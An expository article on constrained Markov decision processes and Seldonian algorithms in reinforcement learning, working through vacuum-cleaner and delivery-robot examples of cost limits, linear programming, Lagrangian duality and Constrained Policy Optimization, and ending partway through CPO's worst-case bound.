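# Constrained Markov decision processes and Seldonian algorithms: safety constraints in reinforcement learning

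## Policies, costs and the two places where probability enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models such a task mathematically, with a measure of harm separate from the reward and a limit on that harm. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is the standard reference, and researchers have since used the model for robots, self-driving cars, medical treatment and the fine-tuning of language models. Seldonian algorithms address a related problem, which is that a system learning from limited data can adopt harmful behaviour that looked safe in the data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced these algorithms in 2019 in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* and named them after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's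 *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm returns a new solution only if it can conclude from the data, at a confidence level the user sets, that the solution stays within the limit.

### States, actions and costs

At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner is in some *state*, which consists of its position, its remaining charge and the objects near its sensors. It takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or turning left, and the action leads to a new state, partly by chance, since a rug may slip or a cat may walk past. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. It may be random, for instance turning left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. One complete cleaning run is a *trajectory*, written τ, or a *history* in Seldonian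 papers.

The *reward* r is a number for each step, say the grams of dust the robot picks up. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a trajectory. When a task has no natural end, researchers use a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, and weight step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a gram of dust at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a gram now. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so discounting acts roughly like a horizon of 100 steps.

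A CMDP adds a *cost* c for each step, here the dollars of damage to the furniture. Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory, C(τ) for its total cost, and d for the limit. The problem is then:

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ d

E stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces. The problem is to find the policy that collects the most dust among those whose average damage per run is at most d. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy that meets every limit is *feasible*.

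A designer could instead subtract the damage from the reward at some fixed rate, say ten grams of dust per dollar. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this because nobody can work out the right rate from the safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing useful. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, below which reducing the damage further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that a limit expresses this point directly.

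Someone still has to write the cost function, and any harm it omits is unconstrained. Critics therefore hold that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not physically strike a human" will transfer between tasks more easily than a reward does. That seems plausible, but developers would still have to get the cost right.

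### What the limit applies to

The constraint in the definition above is an *expectation constraint*, so it limits only the average cost over runs. Suppose the limit is d = 5 dollars per run. The "lamp policy" takes a fast route past a floor lamp. It does no damage in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it breaks the lamp, which costs $100. Its expected cost is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5. The "scraping policy" avoids the lamp but scrapes the skirting board exactly five times in every run, at a dollar a scrape, so its expected cost is also 5. Both policies are feasible, and under the CMDP the better one is whichever collects more dust. Many safe runs can therefore offset a rare catastrophe, a weakness that Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) call "expectation myopia" in *SteinGate*.

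Other constraints separate the two policies. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

| Constraint | Condition | Lamp policy | Scraping policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | average total cost at most 5 | 5, passes | 5, passes |
| Chance | at most 1% of trajectories cost more than 5 | 5%, fails | 0%, passes |
| Conditional value at risk | worst 10% of trajectories cost at most 20 on average | 50, fails | 5, passes |
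| Every step | no single step costs more than 1 | 100, fails | 1, passes |
| Probability one | total cost is at most 5 with certainty | fails | passes |

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that a single trajectory's cost exceeds a given amount, but not how far the cost exceeds it. It is stricter than a limit on the average for the lamp policy but not for every policy, although *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes it as the stronger requirement. For example, a policy that sets fire to the curtains in 0.5% of runs, at a cost of 10,000, passes the 1% chance constraint in the table, but its expected cost is 50, ten times the limit on the average.

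*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes the severity into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction of trajectories. Among the worst 10% of the lamp policy's runs, half cost 100 and half cost nothing, which gives 50; for the curtain policy the same calculation gives 500. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the formula that algorithms use:

CVaR = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, C(τ) − ν)] / (1 − α)

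With α = 0.9, the formula reaches its minimum for the lamp policy at ν = 0, where it gives 5/0.1 = 50. The meaning of α varies between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses it as this formula does, so that the worst cases make up a fraction 1 − α of the total, while *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines them as the worst α per cent.

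A limit on total or average cost is not appropriate for some harms. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. Releasing it in the wrong place once is an irreversible failure, whatever happens at the other steps. They therefore require the cost of each transition to stay below its own limit.

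The remaining constraint in the table limits the total cost and requires the limit to hold with probability one, or "almost surely". Sootla and colleagues motivate it with the example of aircraft, for which a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough. Their method adds the remaining safety budget to the state, so the policy can choose a more careful route when little is left. For example, three one-dollar scrapes reduce a budget of $5 to $2. Once the budget runs out, a penalty replaces the normal objective. The penalty is infinite in theory but a large finite number in practice, so the algorithm solves the intended problem only approximately. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a limit on the total is equivalent to a limit at every step, with the remaining budget as the limit for that step. They also note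 that such a strict constraint usually lowers the reward. If the cat poses even a small risk on every route through the living room, the only feasible policy may be to stay in the dock.

The expectation constraint is popular mainly for computational reasons. Expected costs add up step by step just as expected rewards do, so when the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves the whole problem. A chance constraint depends on the full distribution of the total cost, and the set of policies that meet it is generally nonconvex, which makes the best one hard to find. Lu and Yi recover a step-by-step calculation by tracking the remaining budget, much as Sootla and colleagues do. Lu and Yi also prove that the data needed to estimate reward grow at the same rate as in an unconstrained problem, but their proof assumes a solver for the hard optimisation, and they do not claim that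 a fast one exists.

With a well-chosen cost, an expectation constraint can also enforce a chance constraint. Let the cost be 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to 0.01 keeps at least 99% of trajectories entirely safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a version of this argument to humanoid and aerial robots, and shows that discounting introduces only a small error, which vanishes as γ approaches 1. However, a policy can satisfy the chance constraint and still fail the expectation constraint. If a policy enters an unsafe state in one run out of 1,000 and stays there for 50 steps, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.05, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 even though 99.9% of its trajectories are safe.

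### Chance over trajectories and chance over data

Every percentage so far describes what happens when a fixed policy runs. In practice, somebody has to estimate how often the lamp falls. Suppose the limit is 2 dollars per run, which the lamp policy exceeds with its expected cost of 5. An owner tries the policy for 20 runs and accepts it if the average damage is at most 2. A single broken lamp would bring the average to 5, so the policy passes only if the lamp never falls, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This 36% is a probability over the data, namely the chance that the sample leads the owner to accept a policy that exceeds the limit. The 5% is a probability over trajectories and doesn't change with the amount of data the owner collects.

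The confidence parameter δ of a Seldonian algorithm belongs to the data. Thomas and colleagues write the requirement as

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns. The function g measures harm in excess of the limit; for an expectation constraint, g(π) = E[C(τ)] − d. Only D is random in this formula. A particular policy either meets the limit or does not, so its probability of being safe is 0 or 1, and δ is instead an upper bound on the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that breaks the limit. If 1,000 households each collected their own data and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05, at most about 50 of them would be expected to receive such a policy. The formula does not restrict how far those policies exceed the limit. In the other homes the lamp may still fall occasionally, because the limit applies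 only to average damage.

Thomas and colleagues explain that testing each candidate policy at the 5% level and choosing the best of those that pass can produce an unsafe policy more than 5% of the time. Each test is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass, so the probability of ending up with one can grow to δ times the number of candidates. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, it can reach 50%. The guarantee therefore has to cover the policy the algorithm returns after its search.

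The two probabilities can also be nested. Thomas and colleagues describe a hypothetical tumour classifier for which g ≤ 0 means that the chance of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. The 0.1% is a probability over patients, while δ is a probability over the training sets that could have produced the classifier. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for a CMDP in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their constraint limits the expected cost, so individual trajectories can still exceed d, and their confidence level covers the randomness of learning. The symbols don't reliably distinguish the two probabilities, since Lu and Yi use δ for the share of bad trajectories they allow and ζ for the risk of unlucky data.

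### Safe at the end, or safe all along

The limit may need to hold during training as well as afterwards, but many algorithms guarantee only that the final policy is feasible. The vacuum cleaner could break a lamp every day for a month of training and still meet that guarantee if it ended with a feasible policy. Such failures are acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a home.

A stricter guarantee is that every policy the system uses while learning is feasible. No method can guarantee this without prior knowledge of the environment, because the system would have no basis for choosing a safe first action. Vignola and colleagues assume a rough prior model of the environment and at least one policy that is safe in every environment consistent with that model. Under these and some technical assumptions, they prove that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy used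 in training meets the expected-cost limit. Zhao and colleagues note that such methods tend to be conservative because they can explore only a restricted part of the environment.

A bound on the total violation during learning lies between these, and its value depends on whether safe runs may offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is 5 and the system alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 10. After 100 runs, the total violation is zero with offsetting and 50 × 5 = 250 if only the excess counts. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) counts only the excess at each step. For experiments, Ray and colleagues prefer a simpler measure, the average cost per step over all of training, but concede that it cannot distinguish wild swings from steady behaviour.

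CMDP methods usually guarantee that the final policy meets a limit on expected cost. Of the algorithms in the survey by Wachi and colleagues that learn by acting under such a limit, only DOPE also has a proven guarantee during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) aimed to nearly satisfy the limit at every update, but Vignola and colleagues classify the method as safe only once learning has converged.

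Seldonian algorithms usually learn from a fixed batch of data that an existing policy has already produced. Their guarantee covers the single policy they return, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over that data. If the evidence is too weak, they return No Solution Found, and the existing policy normally stays in use. The algorithm runs no new policy while it learns, so learning adds no new danger, although the existing policy may have done harm while gathering the data. In the reinforcement learning algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, the constraint is itself an expectation over trajectories, so a policy can satisfy it with high confidence and still cause serious harm on some trajectories.

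## A delivery robot with known risks: solving a constrained problem exactly

A CMDP with one state and two actions is small enough to solve by hand if its probabilities are known. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes at a depot and returns there after every trip. The short route earns a reward of 10 and has a collision probability of 0.10. The long route earns 6 and has a collision probability of 0.01. Each collision has a constraint cost of 1. The discount factor is γ = 0.99, and the expected discounted number of collisions must be at most d = 5.

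The discounted weights of all the trips add up to 100. A robot that always takes the short route therefore earns 1,000 but has 10 expected collisions, twice the limit. A robot that always takes the long route has 1 expected collision but earns only 600. The best policy is somewhere between the two.

### The occupancy measure and the linear program

The standard method solves for the *occupancy measure* of a policy rather than for the policy itself. This is the discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state:

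x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the system is in state s and takes action a at step t)

Some authors multiply this by 1 − γ so that the weights add up to 1. Without that factor, the robot's two weights, x(short) and x(long), add up to 100. The total reward is 10·x(short) + 6·x(long), and the expected number of collisions is 0.10·x(short) + 0.01·x(long). Both are linear in the weights, but in a problem with many states they are usually not linear in the policy, because changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the system reaches the others.

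Only some sets of weights correspond to a real policy. The weight on each state has to equal the weight that flows into it:

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum on the right runs over all the states and actions that could have come just before. The robot starts at the depot and always returns there, so its total weight X satisfies X = 1 + 0.99X, which gives 100. The whole problem is now a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear function under linear constraints:

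maximise 10·x(short) + 6·x(long)

subject to x(short) + x(long) = 100, 0.10·x(short) + 0.01·x(long) ≤ 5, and both weights ≥ 0

Substituting x(long) = 100 − x(short) turns the collision limit into 1 + 0.09·x(short) ≤ 5, so x(short) can be at most 44.4. Moving one unit of weight from the long route to the short one adds 4 to the reward, so the best solution sets x(short) to 44.4 and x(long) to 55.6, for a total reward of about 778. Dividing each weight by the total for its state gives a policy that takes the short route at random with probability 4/9.

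This policy ignores everything that happened on earlier trips, but remembering them would not help. Csaba Szepesvári explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that for any policy, including one that depends on the full history, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

### How much randomness a constraint requires

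An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. In the robot's problem, however, the best policy randomizes between routes and earns 178 more units of reward than the only feasible policy that takes the same route every time, which earns 600.

The number of constraints in the linear program determines how much randomness an optimal policy may need. As the chapter *Linear programming formulation* explains, a basic solution (a corner of the set of allowed solutions) has at most as many positive weights as there are constraints. Without a cost limit, there is one flow equation per state. Every visited state needs at least one positive weight, so each visited state gets exactly one action. Each cost limit allows one more positive weight, so a CMDP with n limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*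 proves a similar bound for problems with infinitely many states.

Equivalently, the optimum mixes at most n + 1 deterministic policies, where n is the number of limits. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, extend this result to undiscounted problems in which some policies might never finish. A mixture can mean drawing one policy at the outset and keeping it. The robot would then take the short route forever with probability 4/9 and the long route forever with probability 5/9. The expected number of collisions would still be 5 and the expected reward 778. However, 44% of owners would have a robot with 10 expected collisions, whereas a fresh draw before each trip would give every owner a robot with 5. The two arrangements have identical occupancy measures, so the constraint does not distinguish between them.

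Randomness is also unnecessary if the robot can count its trips. If it repeatedly makes five long trips followed by four short ones, it has 4.90 expected collisions and earns a reward of about 773, almost the optimum. This could matter in practice, since Szepesvári points out that customers and engineers find random decisions hard to accept, and that such decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation.

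The problem becomes much harder if the policy must be both deterministic and memoryless. Even checking whether a feasible policy of this kind exists is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The proof, which Szepesvári credits to Eugene Feinberg, uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once. The states are cities, the actions are roads, and each departure from the home city gives a reward of 1. With N cities and γ = 1/2, a deterministic policy's total discounted reward is exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it returns home every N steps after visiting every other city. Two constraints can force the total to equal that number, so a fast feasibility test would also solve the round-trip problem. If the policy may randomise, the test becomes a linear program again, at least when all the constraints share one discount factor.

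The best policy can also depend on where the system is likely to start, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. Szepesvári gives an example with a left and a right state in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right adds 1 to the total reward but subtracts 1 from a second total, which must average at least 0. Starting on the right adds 1 to both totals, and staying on the left adds nothing. If every run starts on the left, the system must always stay there. If a quarter of the runs start on the right, their surplus allows the others to move right a third of the time, just as good runs offset bad ones under the lamp policy.

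### Can a penalty replace the limit?

Raising the limit from 5 to 6 would let x(short) grow by 1/0.09 = 11.1, and each unit is worth 4, so the reward would rise by 44.4. This is the Lagrange multiplier λ, the price of one collision in units of reward. (It equals the short-route weight only by coincidence.)

The natural fixed penalty is therefore about 44.4 per collision. The table shows what the robot would do if this penalty, or a lower or higher one, replaced the limit.

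| Penalty per collision | Short route, net reward per trip | Long route, net reward per trip | Best policy | Expected collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 6.0 | 5.6 | always short | 10 |
| 44.4 (exactly 400/9) | 5.56 | 5.56 | any policy | between 1 and 10 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 5.5 | always long | 1 |

The robot always takes the short route if the penalty is below 44.4 and always takes the long route if it is above 44.4. At exactly 44.4, every policy is optimal, including the one that takes the short route on 44% of trips, so the penalty doesn't favor that policy over the others.

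Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". Adding the costs to the reward as a penalty produces an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimum, so solving it may return a deterministic policy even when every such policy is suboptimal in the original problem. He compares this with playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. Every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only choosing uniformly at random gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, the right policy in a CMDP is the one that would remain best if λ could readjust in response.

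The argument bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* likewise includes constrained problems among those that no fixed reward function over states and actions can express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds.

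The robot's difficulty also arises in a natural task from *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in the region between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the task. If the designer instead gives a fixed reward for time in each region, the agent either settles in one of the outer regions or returns to the middle as often as it can, and both behaviors violate the requirements. The exception is when all three rewards are equal, which makes every policy equally good.

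How much reward a fixed penalty loses depends on which routes are available. Suppose the robot also has a middle route with a reward of 8.5 and a collision probability of 0.04. Any penalty between 25 and 83 makes it take the middle route every time, which earns 850 over 100 trips with 4 expected collisions. The constrained optimum takes the short route on one trip in six and the middle route on the others, and earns 875. The penalty loses 3% of the optimal reward, compared with 23% when there were only two routes. With many routes, a well-chosen penalty may come close enough to the constrained optimum.

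Choosing the penalty well is harder, because the right range depends on the rewards and the risks. In the two-route problem, if the reward for the long route falls from 6 to 5, the critical penalty rises from 44.4 to 55.6. With a penalty of 50, the robot used to stay on the long route, but now it takes the short route on every trip. The limit of 5 collisions would still mean the same thing, which supports Ray and colleagues' case for limits.

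### Strong duality and its conditions

A penalty does give the right value for the problem, even though it fails to give the right policy. For any policy π with total reward R and total cost C, the *Lagrangian* charges λ for each unit of cost above the limit and refunds λ for each unit below it:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Let D(λ) be the highest value any policy can reach at a given λ. For the robot, this is the larger of 1,000 − 5λ, from always taking the short route, and 600 + 4λ, from always taking the long one. A feasible policy never incurs a net charge, so D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible reward. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this upper bound as low as possible. The minimum is where the two lines cross, at λ = 44.4. Both equal 778 there, the same value the linear program gave. When the two answers agree, the problem has *strong duality*, or a zero duality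 gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality holds for discounted problems with bounded rewards and costs, provided that some policy stays strictly below every cost limit (*Slater's condition*). The robot's problem meets this condition because always taking the long route stays 4 collisions below the limit, so its Slater gap ζ is 4.

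Their proof is based on how the best reward changes with the limit. For the robot, it is 600 at a limit of 1, rises by 44.4 for each further collision allowed, and stays at 1,000 from a limit of 10 onwards. If the slope of this curve never increases, strong duality follows when Slater's condition holds. The curve has this shape in general because a weighted average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, so the result holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy itself. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already shown that the duality gap vanishes for certain total-cost problems with infinitely many states.

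Problems about the long-run average per step, rather than a discounted total, need separate treatment. Altman's 1999 book established strong duality for the *unichain* case, where the system eventually stays within a single group of states under every policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) extended this result to *weakly communicating* problems, where some policy can move between any two of the states that matter in the long run, although another policy might get stuck among a few of them. The achievable occupancy measures no longer form a convex set, but the paper shows that the only missing points are on the boundary and do not affect the optimal value. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions and at least one feasible policy, but not Slater's condition.

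They leave open the *multichain* case, in which the system may be unable to move between separate groups of states. In that case, according to *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, an optimal policy may have to change over time as well as randomise.

Slater's condition is still useful in average-reward problems because it limits how large λ can be. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the best multiplier is at most 1/ζ, where ζ is the Slater gap. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) takes this bound from Yu and colleagues. The robot's Slater gap is 0.04 collisions per trip. Converting its rewards to the 0-to-1 scale and back gives a bound of 250 units of reward per collision, well above the best multiplier of 44.4. If the safest policy only just met the limit, the bound would be very large and would barely narrow the range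 of λ that an algorithm has to search.

### Why the last policy can break the limit

Many algorithms search for λ by trial and error. They find a good policy for the current λ, then raise λ if that policy exceeds the limit and lower it if the policy stays below. Constrained methods for neural networks often use the same kind of update. Suppose the robot's λ starts at 0 and changes after each round by the expected number of collisions minus 5. While λ is below 44.4, the best policy is always to take the short route, so λ rises by 5 each time. Once λ passes 44.4, the best policy is always to take the long route, and λ falls by 4.

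After nine rounds λ reaches 45, then repeats the cycle 45, 41, 46, 42, 47, 43, 48, 44, 49. In each cycle, four policies take only the short route and five take only the long one. Their average is exactly right, with 5 expected collisions and a reward of 778. But even though the duality gap is zero, none of them is the policy the owner wants, and training that stops at an arbitrary round has a 4 in 9 chance of leaving the robot with 10 expected collisions.

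Researchers took some time to separate these two facts. In 2019 Paternain and colleagues described the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, and concluded that algorithms which adjust λ converge to the optimal solution. Two years later the same four researchers, with Calvo-Fullana as first author, showed that the policy may never settle. In their three-region task, the agent's probability of staying in one of the outer regions kept jumping between 0 and 1, although on average it spent the required third of its time there. When they updated the policy by small gradient steps instead of solving for it afresh each round, it took about 8,000 more rounds to switch after λ crossed its critical value, so the temporary violations were larger.

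One remedy is to keep every policy from training and deploy one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the limit holds only on average over the random choice. The second weakness also appears in the case where 44% of owners receive the dangerous robot.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep adjusting λ after deployment and to train a policy that takes the current λ as part of its state. The multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements, much like the robot's timetable of five long trips and four short ones. They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and that the loss of reward shrinks as the adjustments to λ get smaller. The agent can still exceed a limit temporarily.

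Szepesvári suggests instead changing the policy slowly and λ quickly. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy converged with these speeds but kept oscillating when they were reversed. He notes that nearly all the CMDP papers that use two speeds had changed the policy quickly and λ slowly. Even with the speeds he suggests, the policy oscillated at first and converged slowly, and he had not seen a complete proof that the method works in general.

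Another option, used by Lu and colleagues, is to add a reward bonus for the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. With a bonus of weight 1, the robot's best response to a penalty λ is to take the short route with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.09λ − 4)). At λ = 45 this is 49% of trips, at λ = 50 it is 38%, and at λ = 46.9 it is the required 44%. The probability now changes gradually with λ, so λ and the policy can converge together. The bonus leaves the robot's optimum unchanged because the limit already fixes the mix of two routes, but with more routes it would move the policy slightly away from the optimum.

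Lu and colleagues tested their method on a problem with one state and two actions, like the robot's. A standard algorithm oscillated, while theirs converged to the optimum with no constraint violation. They also proved that the final policy comes within ε of the optimum after roughly 1/ε³·⁵ updates, so each halving of the error could take about 11 times as many updates. This is slow, but faster than earlier methods of this kind that make no assumption about which states the system can start in.

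### Road maintenance and the need for a known model

CMDPs come from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. Routledge, the publisher of Altman's book, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low while maximising throughput. An early application was highway maintenance in Arizona. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) reports that the system chose maintenance policies for 7,400 miles of road and saved $14 million in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. The system modelled road wear as a Markov process and, according to *20/30 Hindsight*, used linear programming to find the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards. *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, by Medury and Madanat,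 notes that it used randomised policies to accommodate budget constraints. Randomness is easier to accept here than in a single robot, because a 44% chance of resurfacing can mean resurfacing 44% of the miles in a given condition.

The linear program assumes that the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are known. Even then, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) point out in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that it can become too large to solve, because the number of constraints grows with the number of states. Strong duality can also fail when the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two values. The gap disappears when the two values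 are equal.

A small error in the model can make the robot exceed its collision limit, because the optimal policy uses the whole allowance of 5 collisions. Suppose the owner knows the risk of the long route but estimates that of the short route from 100 test trips, and the robot happens to collide 8 times. The linear program then uses a risk of 0.08 instead of the true 0.10, and its solution takes the short route on 57% of trips, which leads to 6.1 expected collisions. Any test with fewer than 10 collisions leads to a policy that exceeds the limit, and the chance of such a test is about 45%.

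## Constrained Policy Optimization and its test in Safety Gym

The linear program for the delivery robot had two unknowns, one for each route. A walking robot has continuous states and actions, so nobody could list every combination, and nobody knows the transition probabilities in advance. One of the simulated robots that Achiam and colleagues trained in 2017 had four legs, a state of 32 numbers and an action of 8. Its policy was a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, that turns each state into probabilities for the possible actions. Training changes the parameters little by little, using data from the robot's trials.

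Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the expected cost close to the limit throughout training. In each round, CPO runs the current policy for 50,000 or 100,000 steps, then uses the data to choose a slightly better one. Checking the new policy against the limit before running it is the hard part, because all the data come from the old policy.

### How CPO updates a policy

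CPO predicts the cost of a new policy from *cost advantages*. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra total cost to expect if the robot takes action a in state s and then returns to its current policy, compared with following the current policy all along. There is an exact formula for the change in expected cost between two policies. It takes the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits, and multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ), the discounted number of steps. CPO cannot know which states the new policy will visit, so it averages over the states in its data instead. The result is the *surrogate*:

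predicted cost = current cost + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s from the current policy and a from the new one

This prediction would be exact for the delivery robot, which is always at the depot when it makes a choice. In most tasks, changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits. Suppose a robot steps onto an icy ledge with probability 0.1, and once there it runs with probability 0.1 and always falls if it runs. The expected number of falls is 0.01. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true figure becomes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The surrogate gives 0.03 because it adds the effect of each change with the other probability at its old value, which leaves out the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1. If both probabilities rise to 0.5, the surrogate gives 0.09, but the true figure is 0.25.

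The error is small for small changes, so CPO limits how far the policy can move in one update. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and requires the average divergence over the visited states to be at most κ. In all the 2017 experiments κ was 0.01. At that setting, the probability of any given set of actions can change by at most about 7 percentage points on average, though it can change more in states that the robot rarely visits. The policies within this distance form the *trust region*, an idea that CPO takes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier algorithm with no cost limit. Each update therefore solves the following problem:

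maximise the average reward advantage, subject to predicted cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ κ

With thousands of parameters, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO therefore treats the reward and the cost as linear in the parameters, and the KL divergence as quadratic. The trust region is then an ellipsoid, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it. With a single constraint, the best point has an explicit formula.

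Suppose the cost limit is 25. If the current policy has a cost of 10 and no step inside the trust region would raise it above 18, the limit makes no difference, and CPO takes the step that increases the reward most. If the current cost is 24, CPO takes the step that increases the reward most among those whose predicted cost is at most 25. If the current cost is 60 and no step inside the trust region would lower it below 52, no policy in the region meets the limit. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. It repeats this in later rounds until some policy in the trust region meets the limit.

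CPO finishes each update with a *backtracking line search*. Because the linear and quadratic formulas are approximations, the proposed step may break the limit on predicted cost or leave the trust region. CPO checks both on its data and shortens the step until it passes. The data come from the old policy, so this check can catch errors in the linear formula but not in the surrogate itself. In the icy ledge example, the check would accept the first update if the limit were 0.03.

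Achiam and colleagues knew that the errors from these approximations could add up, so they built in a safety margin. They trained a second, smaller neural network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. They added this probability to the cost, so that the robot was penalized even for getting close to danger.

### The robot experiments of 2017

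Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, a robot earned reward for running around a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip across the middle. For the simplest robot, a moving point, the circle had a radius of 15 and the strip extended 2.5 to either side of the centre. The best safe path therefore followed the short arcs of the circle inside the strip and ran along the strip's edges between them. In Gather, the robot earned 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb.

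| Task and robot | Steps per run | Cost limit d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle, point | 50–65 | 5 |
| Circle, four-legged "ant" | 500 | 10 |
| Circle, humanoid | 1,000 | 10 |
| Gather, point | 15 | 0.1 |
| Gather, ant | 500 | 0.2 |

Each point robot was trained 5 times and each of the other robots 10 times, with a discount factor of 0.995. CPO kept the cost almost exactly at the limit for the point robots and approximately at the limit for the others. Plain TRPO exceeded the limit in every task, so the limits conflicted with the reward.

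"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compares CPO with a Lagrangian method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ during training. That method usually ended with a safe policy but exceeded the cost limit during training. The ant in the Circle task stayed within its limit until about round 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting with λ at 1,000 kept the point robots safe but could greatly reduce their reward.

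Fixed penalties did worse. On the ant's Circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. The delivery robot's fixed penalty had the same problem.

These results looked good for CPO, but they have two weaknesses. First, most of the curves show the cost with the safety margin included, because CPO was limiting that quantity. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO nearly met the limit even without the margin, and the margin removed most of the remaining error. Second, although the Lagrangian method had the same trust region and line search as CPO, Achiam and colleagues tried only two speeds for adjusting λ, and the method's behaviour depends heavily on that speed.

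### What the worst-case bound permits

CPO also comes with a theorem. If an update solves the problem above, the expected cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, ε = 1 means that in some state the new policy's choice of action raises or lowers the expected number of unsafe steps by one.

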